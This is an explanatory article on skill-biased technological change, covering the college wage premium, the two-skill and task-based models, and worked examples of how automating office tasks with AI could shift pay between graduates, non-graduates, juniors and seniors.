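# Skill-biased technological change and who gains or loses when AI automates white-collar work

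## What skill-biased technological change claims

Skill-biased technological change is technical change that raises employers' demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Economists use the idea to explain why the pay of American college graduates rose relative to that of other workers after about 1980, even though the number of graduates kept growing. They have usually pointed to computers as the cause. The theory is now the starting point for arguments about which office workers will end up richer or poorer because of generative AI, software that produces text, code and analysis on request.

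Suppose an accounting firm employs four clerks, who finished their education at high school, to enter invoices and file receipts. Four junior analysts, with accounting degrees and a year or two of practice, reconcile the accounts and draft reports. Two partners, with the same degrees and decades of practice, check and sign the reports and handle the difficult cases. The firm then buys bookkeeping software that reads invoices and posts them to the ledger. The firm needs fewer hours from the clerks, while the analysts get clean figures sooner and the partners can take on more clients. The software is skill-biased because it reduces the firm's demand for clerks relative to its demand for graduates, even if enough new clients arrive for the firm to keep all four clerks.

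### Skill, supply and demand

In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, Acemoglu and Autor (2010) define a skill as a worker's capabilities for performing tasks, and a task as a unit of work that produces something. Capabilities are hard to observe, so most studies use schooling instead. Acemoglu and Autor treat college graduates as skilled and high-school graduates as unskilled, an approximation they call useful but coarse. By that rule, a high-school graduate who has run payroll for thirty years is unskilled, while a newly hired analyst with a college degree is skilled. Much of the confusion about AI and skill comes from this shortcut.

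The college premium is the percentage by which college-educated workers' average pay exceeds that of high-school-educated workers. If college graduates average $1,500 a week and high-school graduates average $1,000, the premium is 50 percent. Acemoglu and Autor put the American premium at 97 percent in 2008. The premium can rise when college graduates' pay goes up, when high-school graduates' pay goes down, or both. In the United States after 1980, falling pay among less-educated men accounted for much of the increase.

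Relative supply is the amount of graduate labour for each unit of non-graduate labour. Relative demand is the amount of graduate labour that employers want per unit of non-graduate labour at a given pay ratio. If universities train more accountants but firms have no more accounting work, accountants' pay moves closer to clerks' pay. If firms want more accountants than universities train, the gap widens.

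Software substitutes for a worker when it lets the employer manage with less of that worker's time, and complements the worker when it makes that time more valuable. A bookkeeping program substitutes for the clerk who typed in invoices and complements the partner who reads the results. Groups of workers can also substitute for one another, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily. For graduates and non-graduates, it is the percentage by which employers raise the ratio of graduates to non-graduates when the relative wage of graduates falls by one percent. At an elasticity of zero, a firm that needs two clerks for every partner keeps that ratio whatever either is paid. At a very high elasticity, it would replace one with the other over a trivial difference in pay. Acemoglu and Autor report that most estimates for American graduates and non-graduates fall between 1.4 and 2.

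Whether this elasticity is above or below one determines whether a group's relative pay rises or falls when technology makes that group more productive. Suppose the elasticity is zero and a new tool lets each partner review twice as many files. Every file still needs the same hours from a clerk, so the firm is now short of clerks and has more partners than it needs. Clerks' pay therefore rises relative to partners' pay. When the elasticity is above one, employers shift enough work towards the more productive group to raise its relative pay. Economists call two groups gross complements when the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. The estimates for graduates and non-graduates are above one, so a technology that makes graduates more productive should widen the college premium.

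### Why a rising premium points to demand

If relative demand for graduates had stayed constant, the growth in their number should have lowered the college wage premium. Acemoglu and Autor report that 5 percent of American women and 7 percent of American men aged 25 to 34 had a four-year degree in 1940, compared with 20 and 27 percent in 1980. The premium did fall in the 1940s and again between 1971 and 1978, when the large, well-educated baby-boom generation was entering the labour market and many men had enrolled in college during the Vietnam War partly to defer military service. In 1976, during the second decline, the economist Richard Freeman published *The Overeducated American*. The premium then rose, and by 2008 it was higher than at any earlier point on record since 1915, even though the relative supply of graduates was still growing, if more slowly than before. Because graduates'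 relative wages and relative supply both rose, relative demand for them must have risen too.

A rival explanation for the growing pay gap between graduates and other workers is that unions weakened and the minimum wage lost value over the same decades, which would hold down the pay of workers without degrees. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, accept that this may explain part of the widening after 1980, but they still give technology the main role because of how employers hired. If clerks had become cheaper only because their union collapsed, firms should have hired more clerks for every analyst. Instead, individual industries and firms moved towards graduates while graduates were getting more expensive.

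This is good evidence that demand shifted, but weaker evidence about the cause, because these studies don't measure technology directly. Economists estimate how much the growth in supply should have changed the premium and attribute the rest of the change to technology, which they usually represent with a smooth time trend. Trade with low-wage countries can also change the demand for skill.

Technology keeps raising the demand for educated workers, schools and universities keep raising the supply, and the pay gap widens when demand grows faster than supply. Autor and colleagues trace this idea to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1974), in *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour*. Tinbergen expected supply to grow faster. In a 1975 book he projected both to 1990, and Haveman (1976), in *A Review Article on Jan Tinbergen's Income Distribution*, reports that he foresaw a fall of 35 to 48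 percent in the ratio of graduates' income to average income in the Netherlands. In the United States the gap widened instead, which Autor and colleagues attribute more to slower growth in schooling than to faster technological change. They estimate that a 10 percent increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers the college premium by about 6 percent. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, judges that Tinbergen's account explains most of the long-run changes in American wages by education from the nineteenth century to around 2015.

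### What the theory implies for AI, and why that is in doubt

Katz notes that earlier general-purpose technologies, including electrification and computers, often favoured better-educated workers. AI is another such technology, and much of its use is by people with degrees in desk jobs. A plain reading of the theory therefore suggests that educated office workers should gain from AI and workers without degrees should fall further behind.

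Technology has not always favoured skilled workers. Acemoglu and Autor recount that in the nineteenth century, factories and interchangeable parts often replaced skilled artisans with workers who had few skills. The version of the theory that economists usually estimate does not allow for machines taking over part of a group's work, because it assumes that new technology makes the whole group more productive in everything they do. In a footnote to *Unpacking Skill Bias* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo name AI as a technology that may take over tasks now done by skilled workers, in which case automation could lower the premium for skill.

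At an accounting firm, bookkeeping software took work from the clerks. A language model that reconciles accounts and drafts the report takes work from the analysts, who have degrees. The partners still have to check and sign the drafts. It is unclear whether the firm will now want more graduates or fewer, and the answer may differ for analysts and partners.

Recent wage data also fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a blog post summarizing research, describes a drop in the American college premium between 2022 and 2026, and the first sustained decline in the relative demand for graduates in a series that starts in 1914. Pay growth slowed most in the occupations most exposed to AI, which employ a disproportionate share of graduates. The researchers link about 28 percent of the drop to this pattern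 and describe the link as noncausal. Most of the drop is therefore left to other causes, and some possible ones predate AI. The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) finds that the long rise in graduates' relative productivity levelled off around 2000. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025), which uses data through 2023, attributes the stalled premium mainly to slower skill-biased technological change. Graduates' advantage had already stopped growing when AI arrived, so a weak premium in 2026 does not by itself show whether AI has helped or hurt them.

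The harder problem for the plain reading is that some new college graduates seem to be losing. In a US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), the new college graduates most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. These graduates have the credential that the theory uses to define skill, but they lack experience.

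One could try to save the theory by counting experience as skill. Heckman (2018), in *The Race between Demand and Supply*, points out that Tinbergen's own list of the attributes that determine pay included work experience and personality as well as education. In practice Tinbergen mostly measured schooling, and Tinbergen (1977), in *Income Distribution*, conceded that this had made the examples in the 1975 book too restricted. The 1977 article treats education and experience as separate variables, using personnel records from AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company. Pay rose with both the education and the experience a job required, though education had nearly three times the weight. But a theory in which technology favours experienced workers differs from one in which it favours educated workers, and the two can make opposite predictions about a 23-year-old graduate.

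### Education, experience and exposure

Much of the disagreement over AI and jobs comes from mixing up three comparisons. The first is between workers with and without a college degree, measured by the college premium. The second is between senior and junior workers, usually measured by the experience premium, which is the ratio of experienced workers' pay to entry-level workers' pay in the same occupation. The third is between occupations with different levels of AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or speed up.

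Invented figures for the accounting firm show how the experience premium can rise while the college premium stays the same. Suppose clerks earn $900 a week, analysts $1,300 and partners $3,400. The six graduates, who are the analysts and partners, average $2,000, or 2.2 times a clerk's pay. After adopting AI for drafting, the firm cuts analysts' pay to $1,200 and raises partners' pay to $3,600. The graduates still average $2,000, so the college premium has not changed. But the experience premium, the ratio of partners' pay to analysts' pay, has risen from 2.6 to 3.0. Comparing pay only by degree would miss this change.

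Suppose instead that the firm leaves everyone's pay alone and dismisses two analysts. The four remaining graduates average $2,350, so the college premium rises even though only graduates lost anything. To guard against this, Acemoglu and Autor compute average pay within forty groups, defined by sex, schooling and years of potential experience, and hold each group's weight fixed over time. But their premium still wouldn't reflect the two lost jobs, because it covers only people who worked full time for at least forty weeks of the year. It also leaves out graduates who never find a first job. Pay and employment should therefore be examined separately, especially for young people.

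Growth in the college premium has varied with workers' experience. Acemoglu and Autor show that the jump in the 1980s was concentrated among workers with less than ten years of potential experience, while the gains from the mid-1990s were larger for those with twenty to twenty-nine years. The St. Louis Fed's *How Does the College Premium Change over a Career?* (2026) likewise finds that the premium varies over working life, in ways that depend on the measure of earnings. Graduates can therefore gain on average even if those early or late in their careers do not.

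Exposure cuts across both of the other divisions. A payroll clerk without a degree works in a highly exposed occupation, while a nurse with a degree spends much of the day on physical care that a language model cannot give. A high exposure score also does not show whether the worker gains or loses. AI can speed up the work of both the partner and the analyst, but it may let the partner serve twice as many clients while leaving the analyst with nothing to draft. Since graduates cluster in exposed occupations, a fall in pay across those occupations would also lower the college premium, even if AI affected graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation equally.

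Any finding about AI and work therefore depends on which groups it compares. The Census Bureau result compares early-career graduates whose fields of study differ in exposure to AI. It is relevant to how AI affects new entrants with degrees, but it cannot show whether they would have done better without going to college.

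## The two-skill model and what it got right and wrong

Economists test the race between schooling and technology with an equation that gives the percentage change in graduates' pay relative to other workers' pay when graduates become more numerous or more productive. The equation comes from a model with only two kinds of worker, which Acemoglu and Autor call the canonical model. The model tracked American pay well until about 1992 and badly after that. Much of the later argument is about the elasticity of substitution between college and high-school labour, which also determines how much the model predicts AI will change the college premium.

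### Deriving the equation

The model has a quantity H of college labour and a quantity L of high-school labour. Researchers usually put college graduates in H, put workers who went no further than high school in L, and split people with some college evenly between the two. Technology enters the model only through the productivity of each group, AH for college labour and AL for high-school labour. If new software lets every graduate do twice as much in an hour, AH doubles.

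Total output Y is

Y = [(AL × L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AH × H)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between college and high-school labour. The formula can describe a firm in which clerks and accountants produce the same set of accounts together. It can equally describe an economy in which graduates make one product, everyone else makes another, and customers switch between the two as prices change.

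Employers in the model compete for workers, so an hour of work earns what the last hour adds to output. For graduates that is

wH = Y^(1/σ) × AH^((σ−1)/σ) × H^(−1/σ)

The wage of high-school workers, wL, has the same form with AL and L in place of AH and H. Dividing the first wage by the second cancels Y. Taking logarithms and looking at small changes then gives the central equation:

d ln(wH/wL) = −(1/σ) d ln(H/L) + ((σ−1)/σ) d ln(AH/AL)

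For small changes, "d ln" is close to a percentage change, so the left side is roughly the percentage change in graduates' pay relative to other workers' pay. The first term on the right is the effect of supply. It is negative because employers take on extra graduates only if graduates become relatively cheaper. When σ is larger, a smaller fall in relative pay is enough.

The second term is the effect of technology, and its sign depends on σ. If AH rises by 1 percent, each hour of a graduate's time yields 1 percent more graduate work, which would raise graduates' relative pay by 1 percent if the price of that work held steady. But the supply of graduate work also rises by 1 percent, so its relative price falls by 1/σ percent. Graduates' relative pay therefore changes by 1 − 1/σ percent, which equals (σ−1)/σ. This is positive when σ is above one (gross substitutes) and negative when σ is below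 one (gross complements).

### Two worked examples

The best-known US estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, is 1.4, so 1/σ is 0.71 and (σ−1)/σ is 0.29. If the relative supply of graduates grows by 3 percent a year, the supply term lowers their relative pay by about 2.1 percent a year. Technology must raise it by the same amount to keep the premium constant. Only 0.29 of each percentage point of growth in AH/AL, graduates' productivity relative to everyone else's, reaches pay, so AH/AL must grow by 7.5 percent a year. At that rate it doubles in just under ten years while the premium stays the same.

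Suppose that AI helps less skilled workers more, as some experiments suggest it can, and raises their productivity by 10 percent relative to graduates'. AH/AL falls by 10 percent and the pay ratio falls by 0.29 times that, or about 2.9 percent. A pay ratio of 1.75 would fall to 1.70, reducing the college premium from 75 to 70 percent. Neither group's pay falls in absolute terms. If graduates' productivity does not change and each group receives half of total pay, graduates' wages rise by about 3.6 percent and other workers' wages by about 6.4 percent.

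With σ = 0.5, the multiplier on technology is −1, and the same AI tool would raise the pay ratio by about 10 percent, because employers would run short of graduates. So a forecast that AI will narrow the college premium because it helps less skilled workers more also assumes that σ is above one. That assumption is fairly safe for college and high-school labour, since nearly all published estimates are above one, though how far above is much less certain.

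### What the model explained

Nobody can observe AH/AL directly, so Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, assumed that technology raised the relative demand for graduates at a steady rate. The equation then has two main unknowns, the yearly trend and σ, which researchers can estimate from pay and employment data. Katz and Murphy used 25 consecutive rounds of the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey, covering about 1.4 million workers. They sorted the workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and years of potential experience. They measured pay only for full-time workers with a strong attachment to work, but counted the hours of everyone who worked, because the self-employed and part-timers are also part of the supply.

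College graduates' pay rose by about 9 percent relative to high-school graduates' between 1963 and 1971, fell by about 11 percent by 1979, and rose by about 12 percent by 1987. A steady trend in demand cannot produce this path alone, but changes in supply can explain the rest, because the number of graduates grew fast in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and more slowly in the 1980s, when it rose. Katz and Murphy estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.4 and a demand trend that would have raised graduates' relative pay by 3.3 percent a year if supply had stayed constant. When Acemoglu and Autor repeated the exercise, they got 1.6 and 2.7 percent. In another replication, *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change* (Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues, 2021), the equation accounts for 57 percent of the variation in the premium over those years. That is a modest figure for 25 data points,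 but the model got the sharp turn at the end of the 1970s right.

Goldin and Katz applied the idea to the whole twentieth century in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2007) and a 2008 book of the same name. The American premium for schooling was exceptionally high around 1900, fell in stages over eight decades, and rose so sharply from the early 1980s that by 2005 the college premium was back at its 1915 level. They attribute the long fall to the spread of mass secondary schooling after about 1910 and of higher education later, and the rise to slower growth in schooling. Autor and colleagues, who extended the series to 2017, found that average schooling at age 30 rose by about 0.8 years a decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by about 0.3 years a decade for those born between 1951 and 1987.

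The table gives their estimates of how supply and demand moved, rounded and in percent a year, with an elasticity of 1.62.

| Period | Relative supply of graduates | Implied relative demand | Graduates' relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 2.6 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| 1939–1959 | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 1999–2017 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The college wage premium hardly changed from 1959 to 1979 because the supply of college-educated workers and the demand for them grew at almost the same rate. After 1979, supply grew more slowly and demand grew a little faster. Comparing 1939–1979 with 1979–2017, Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the change in the premium's growth to slower supply growth and 38 percent to faster demand growth.

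The demand column is calculated as the growth the model needs to reconcile the other two columns, so it also includes the effects of anything else that moved pay. Across the whole century, the equation accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in the premium, but only because Autor and colleagues let the demand trend change pace in 1959 and again in 1992. The second change is a slowdown, which they call puzzling because computers were spreading fast in the 1990s.

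### The plateau after 2000

Katz and Murphy's version of the model assumes that relative demand for college graduates grows at a steady rate. Acemoglu and Autor fitted it to data from 1963–1987 and used it to predict the college wage premium in later years. The predictions were accurate until 1992, but from then until 2008 the model predicted a rise of 25 log points, and the actual rise was 12 (a log point is roughly a 1 percent change in the pay ratio).

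The college wage premium has plateaued since 2000. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?* puts it at 39 percent in 1980 and 79 percent in 2000. It draws on a series by Bengali and colleagues, in which the unadjusted premium moved between about 67 and 80 percent from 2000 to 2023. In 2023 it was 75 percent, or 71 percent after adjustment for age and race. A two-skill model estimated on data up to 1996 overshoots the actual 2023 premium by about 25 log points.

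The growing number of graduates is part of the explanation. The total supply of college labour overtook that of high-school labour around 2018, and did so among women around 2010. But Bengali and colleagues think demand explains most of the change. They estimate that demand raised the college premium steadily until the mid-1980s and more slowly after that, and has lowered it since about 2010. The number of online job advertisements for college graduates has also fallen since 2010 relative to the number for high-school graduates, which gives their estimates some support from outside the model.

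Bengali and colleagues' model fits well because it lets σ change. They estimate an elasticity of about 2.5 for 1961–1996 and about 6.0 for 1997–2023, which means that college and high-school workers have become much easier to substitute for one another. But with so much flexibility, the estimated effect of extra graduates on the premium turns slightly positive at the end of the period, which makes no economic sense, and they place little weight on that result.

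Valletta, one of the three, had earlier concluded in *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* that demand weakened partly because technology removed many middle-skill jobs and partly because employers' demand for advanced cognitive skills fell in general. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand had made the second point central in a 2016 paper, *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*. They argue that demand for skill rose until the technology boom ended in 2000 and then fell, because firms need many managers, engineers and analysts while they install a new technology and fewer once it is running. If they are right, graduates' prospects can worsen after an investment boom even if the technology never takes over any of their work.

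Bowlus and colleagues also find that the growth of skill bias slowed after the 2001 recession, but they estimate that the slowdown lasted less than a decade and that the old trend resumed after the recession of 2008–09. This contradicts Bengali and colleagues, who estimate that demand fell in those years. Both teams use the same government survey, but they disagree because each has to infer demand from pay and supply, and they measure pay, supply and σ differently.

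### The timing objection

The best-known critique of the theory, Card and DiNardo's *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002), argues that the timing is wrong. If computers widened American pay gaps in the 1980s, the gaps should have kept widening in the 1990s as computers improved, but wage inequality stabilised. Card and DiNardo add that the theory does not explain why the pay gap between men and women narrowed, why the gap between racial groups did not change, or why the college premium rose so much more for younger workers than older ones.

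Acemoglu and Autor suggest that inventors and firms may develop technologies to suit the available workers. Growth in the supply of graduates slowed in the 1980s, which would have made new tools for graduates less profitable and could have slowed the growth in demand for graduates a decade later. This would explain the timing, but it requires dropping the idea that technology advances at its own pace, regardless of which workers are available.

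Bowlus and colleagues reply that the slowdown of the 1990s comes from assuming a smooth trend. In one alternative, they let the demand for skill jump or change pace at each recession, on the theory that firms reorganise when business is slack. In another, they replace the time trend with the share of national income that firms invest in information technology. Neither version shows a slowdown in the 1990s. The second is more convincing because it ties demand to something researchers can observe. The first lets the trend change at every recession, which makes it easy to fit almost any history, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the model is right.

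One answer to Card and DiNardo's point about younger workers is that younger and older graduates are imperfect substitutes, so a shortage of young graduates raises their own pay most. Fewer men enrolled in college after the Vietnam War, and the college premium for young workers rose soon afterwards. Acemoglu and Autor estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 3.7 between workers with the same schooling but different experience. Bengali and colleagues, who divide workers by age and sex, estimate 9 to 13.

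Bowlus and colleagues prefer the explanation that college graduates born in the 1950s were better workers, relative to high-school graduates, than those born earlier. The jump in the college premium moved to older workers as this group aged. It ended around 1990 for workers with 5 years of experience, around 2000 for those with 15, and around 2010 for those with 25.

The dispute matters for AI because the central equation applies to any two groups of workers, including junior and senior graduates. The estimates just given are all above one. Taken at face value, they imply that a tool that raises junior graduates' productivity more than senior graduates' should also raise juniors' relative pay.

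### How much productivity growth the model needs

Acemoglu and Restrepo object that the model requires more technical progress than the United States had. With Katz and Murphy's elasticity of 1.4 and AL held constant, AH would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year to produce the rise in the premium between 1963 and 1987, while the supply of graduates was growing. Growth in AH also raises total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, in proportion to graduates' share of the value the economy produces. With a share of about one-sixth, they calculate that total factor productivity would have grown by at least 1.9 percent a year. It grew by only 1.2 percent a year in that period. They report the same mismatch for 1992–2008.

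The number is so large because the elasticity is low. At 1.4, less than a third of any gain in graduates' relative productivity reaches their relative pay, so the model can explain moderate changes in pay only with enormous productivity gains. Bowlus and colleagues argue that the true elasticity is higher, which would remove most of the problem.

A worker's wage is the price of skill multiplied by the amount of skill the worker has. Most studies assume that a 30-year-old graduate in 2000 had as much skill as one in 1965. Bowlus and colleagues instead estimate the price from the pay of workers near the end of their careers, whose skills have more or less stopped growing (men aged 50 to 59 with degrees and men aged 46 to 55 without). If the same group's pay rises from one year to the next, the price must have risen. Dividing total pay by that price gives the amount of skill supplied. By this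 measure, the price of college skill rose only modestly, and much of the growth in the college premium came from graduates becoming more skilled relative to other workers.

With these measures and smooth trends like those in earlier studies, their estimates of σ run from 2.3 to 7.9, depending on the period and the form of the trend. When they allow demand to shift at recessions, the estimates run from about 4.0 to 5.2. If computers made some older graduates' knowledge obsolete, the method would count that loss of skill as a fall in the price of skill. The separate estimates for 1963–1987 and 1988–2008 are also too imprecise to rule out that extra graduates had no effect on their relative pay. But the conventional method does worse on the later period, giving a negative elasticity, which the theory does not allow.

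The next table repeats the two worked examples with different elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Source | Yearly growth in AH/AL needed to offset 3% growth in graduates' relative supply | Change in graduates' relative pay if less skilled workers' relative productivity rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Invented | −6.0% | +10.0% |
| 1.4 | Katz and Murphy | 7.5% | −2.9% |
| 1.62 | Autor and colleagues | 4.8% | −3.8% |
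| 2.5 | Bengali and colleagues, 1961–1996 | 2.0% | −6.0% |
| 4.0 | Bowlus and colleagues | 1.0% | −7.5% |
| 6.0 | Bengali and colleagues, 1997–2023 | 0.6% | −8.3% |

At an elasticity of 4, the model requires less than a seventh of the productivity growth it requires at 1.4, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's calculation is much less persuasive. The higher estimates also change the forecast for AI. At an elasticity of 6 rather than 1.4, the same tool for less skilled workers would narrow the premium nearly three times as much, and an extra wave of graduates would lower graduates' relative pay much less.

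### Falling wages and diverging graduates

A higher elasticity does not help explain the fall in real wages among less-educated men. In Katz and Murphy's data, the real weekly pay of men with a high-school diploma and up to five years of experience fell by about 18 percent between 1979 and 1987. According to Bengali and colleagues, the real earnings of male high-school graduates have mostly drifted down since 1980, while those of women with the same schooling have risen.

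In the two-skill model, with σ above one, technical progress of either kind raises both wages. A more productive accountant needs more help from clerks, which raises clerks' pay even as accountants pull further ahead. More graduates should also raise the pay of non-graduates, who become relatively scarce. The real wage of high-school workers can therefore fall only if their own supply grows or if technology gets worse. Acemoglu and Autor rule out the first explanation for the United States, and few economists believe that technology got worse there in the 1980s.

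Defenders of the model can attribute part of the fall in less educated workers' pay to weaker unions or a lower real minimum wage. Lower skill could also explain part of it. Bowlus and colleagues find that recent generations of high-school graduates brought less skill to work than earlier ones, and the group that stopped at high school may have changed as more young people went to college. But the model still can't represent a machine taking over a worker's job, which is the most obvious way for technology to lower someone's pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if automation displaced less skilled workers, productivity growth of as little as 0.54 percent a year could explain the whole rise in the college premium from 1963 to 1987.

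The model also explains little about differences among graduates. In its basic form, each graduate supplies some amount of the same skill at the same price per unit, so a 10 percent rise in that price raises every graduate's pay by 10 percent and leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged. Autor and colleagues find that rising returns to schooling explain 75 percent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 38 percent between 2000 and 2017. Most of the later growth came from widening gaps among college graduates, while inequality among workers without degrees hardly changed. At the accounting firm, the model could describe software that raises the pay of partners and analysts together relative to clerks, but not a language model that makes the partners richer and leaves the analysts, who have the same degrees, with less to do.

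## From skills to tasks

Firms that bought computers also employed more graduates, and economists called this skill bias. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, objected that the term names the pattern without explaining it. Their explanation starts from what computers do. A computer follows instructions, so it can take over a task once a programmer can write down every step. A later model based on their work divides production into tasks that workers and machines compete to perform.

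### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor and colleagues compare the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. Both machines need a program that specifies what to do in every case. The computer is far cheaper to run, and because it works on symbols such as numbers and words, it can also do office work.

A task is routine, in this sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. It is non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them, even if people find the task easy. To explain why such tasks exist, Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Driving through city traffic, for example, counted as non-routine in 2003, although most adults could do it without much thought.

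They also separate cognitive tasks, which process information, from manual ones. This gives four kinds of work.

| | Cognitive | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Bookkeeping, handling cash, connecting telephone calls | Monitoring the temperature of a steel line, moving windscreens into place |
| Non-routine | Solving new problems, managing people, persuading clients | Driving through city traffic |

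Computers replaced people in routine tasks and made non-routine cognitive work more valuable. A lawyer with a searchable database does better research, and a manager with current sales figures makes better decisions. Computers had little effect on non-routine manual work.

Autor and colleagues put this into a small model. Output is

Q = (LR + C)^(1−β) × LN^β

where LR is routine labour, C is computer capital, LN is non-routine labour and β is the weight of non-routine work in production. LR and C are simply added together because a computer can do anything a routine worker does, so routine workers can earn no more than the computer costs. If β is one half and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper, pay for a unit of routine work falls by 10 percent and pay for a unit of non-routine work rises by about 10 percent. Some workers then move from routine to non-routine work. Firms end up using more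 routine work than before, but computers do all of the increase.

In the nineteenth century, new office machines created more information to handle, so firms hired many more clerks. Computers also increased the amount of clerical work, but they could do that work themselves.

### What the job data showed

To test the theory, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work as well as how much schooling they had. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government handbook whose examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They chose five of its ratings to represent the kinds of task. The rating for routine cognitive work, for example, measures whether a job requires keeping to set limits and standards. They matched the ratings to census and survey data on workers from 1960 to 1998 and ranked each occupation by percentile among the jobs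 of 1960.

Between 1970 and 1998, the average job's score fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 points for routine manual tasks. It rose by 6.8 points for analytical tasks and 11.5 points for tasks that involve managing and dealing with people. Routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before most firms had computers.

The shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest, though it had no significant link to computer adoption in the 1960s. Industries that did more routine work in 1960 also tended to use more computers in 1997, as the theory predicts, but the amount of routine work explains only about a tenth of the differences in computer use between industries.

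High-school graduates in fast-computerising industries also moved out of routine work, so the shift did not come mainly from employers replacing less educated workers with college graduates. Tasks also changed within jobs that kept the same title. In 1976 the government described a secretary's work mainly as typing, shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 secretaries were training new staff and doing research on the internet.

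Task shifts linked to computers explain 20 to 25 percent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998, if the tasks in each job stay the same and only the number of people doing it changes. Including task changes within occupations and looking only at 1980–1998 raises the figure to between 60 and 90 percent. Autor and colleagues' summary figure of 60 percent therefore depends on the examiners' judgement of how jobs had changed, and the examiners chose which jobs to rate again partly because they expected changes. Autor and colleagues call the calculation illustrative because it also treats computer adoption as the cause of the task changes.

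### The shrinking middle

Much routine work was in middle-paying jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. Managers and professionals, who mostly do non-routine cognitive work, earn more. Many service jobs pay less and often involve physical work in changing surroundings, which is hard to program. If computers take over routine tasks, employment should shrink in the middle of the pay scale and grow at both ends.

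Highly paid occupations that need a lot of education grew quickly, and so did poorly paid ones that need little. Economists call this job polarisation, and Acemoglu and Autor document it in both the United States and the European Union. American earnings also grew unevenly along the pay scale, while the gap between college and high-school pay kept widening. The two-skill model can explain the widening gap, but it has no middle group that could fall behind.

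Polarisation could in principle have come from a fall in the number of workers with middling skills. Acemoglu and Autor reject this as a full explanation because workers with the same skills moved between occupations. A person's occupation also came to explain more of the differences in pay.

They also consider offshoring. Computers let a firm send a task to workers abroad as well as automate it, and the result is much the same for the clerk who used to do it. Data on occupations alone can't distinguish offshoring from automation.

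### How the task model assigns work

Acemoglu and Autor turned these ideas into a model with three groups of workers (low, medium and high skill) and a wide range of tasks. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) presents the current version, which allows any number of groups. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply.

Suppose an accounting firm pays a clerk $22.50 an hour and an analyst $32.50. The clerk can post 30 invoices an hour and the analyst 40, so each invoice costs the firm 75 cents if the clerk posts it and 81 cents if the analyst does. Reconciling an account takes the clerk four hours and the analyst two, so it costs $90 if the clerk does it and $65 if the analyst does. The firm therefore gives the invoices to the clerk and the reconciling to the analyst, even though the analyst is faster at both. Economists say that the clerk has a comparative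 advantage in posting invoices, the task where the clerk is least far behind. Because the analyst earns 1.44 times as much, the firm uses the analyst only for tasks that the analyst does at least 1.44 times as fast.

Then a software company offers to post invoices for 70 cents each. The firm buys the software, and the clerk loses that task. The boundary between human and machine work has moved, although the clerk posts invoices as well as before.

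This is the model's definition of automation. Other technological improvements don't move the boundary, and they affect pay differently. If the firm already had bookkeeping software and buys a faster version, nobody loses a task. In the simplest case, where no two groups can do the same task, every worker's pay rises by the same percentage.

To keep the model workable, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can do. This rules out a technology that takes over all of a group's tasks. The assumption seems safe for spreadsheets and welding robots, but less so for AI that keeps learning new kinds of office work.

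### Task shares and the college premium

With two groups, graduates and everyone else, the model gives an equation for the college premium. Acemoglu and Restrepo write it as

d ln(wH/wL) = −(1/σ) d ln(H/L) + ((σ−1)/σ) d ln(AH/AL) + (1/λ) d ln(ΓH/ΓL)

The first two terms are the supply and technology terms of the two-skill model, and the third is new. ΓH and ΓL are the shares of all tasks that graduates and non-graduates perform, with each task weighted by how productive the group is at it. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how readily firms use more of a task when it becomes cheaper. When λ is below one, the tasks a group does slowly count for more, because they take up more of its working time.

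When machines take over some of the tasks of non-graduates, and neither supply nor general productivity changes, the result is simple:

Percentage change in graduates' relative pay = (1/σ) × percentage of their tasks that non-graduates lose

With σ = 1.4, if non-graduates lose 5 percent of their tasks, graduates' relative pay rises by about 3.6 percent. If graduates earned 1.75 times as much as non-graduates before, they now earn 1.81 times as much, so the college premium rises from 75 to 81 percent.

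If graduates lose 5 percent of their tasks instead, their relative pay falls by about 3.6 percent and the premium drops from 75 to 69 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo had this case in mind in 2020 when they wrote that AI might replace skilled workers.

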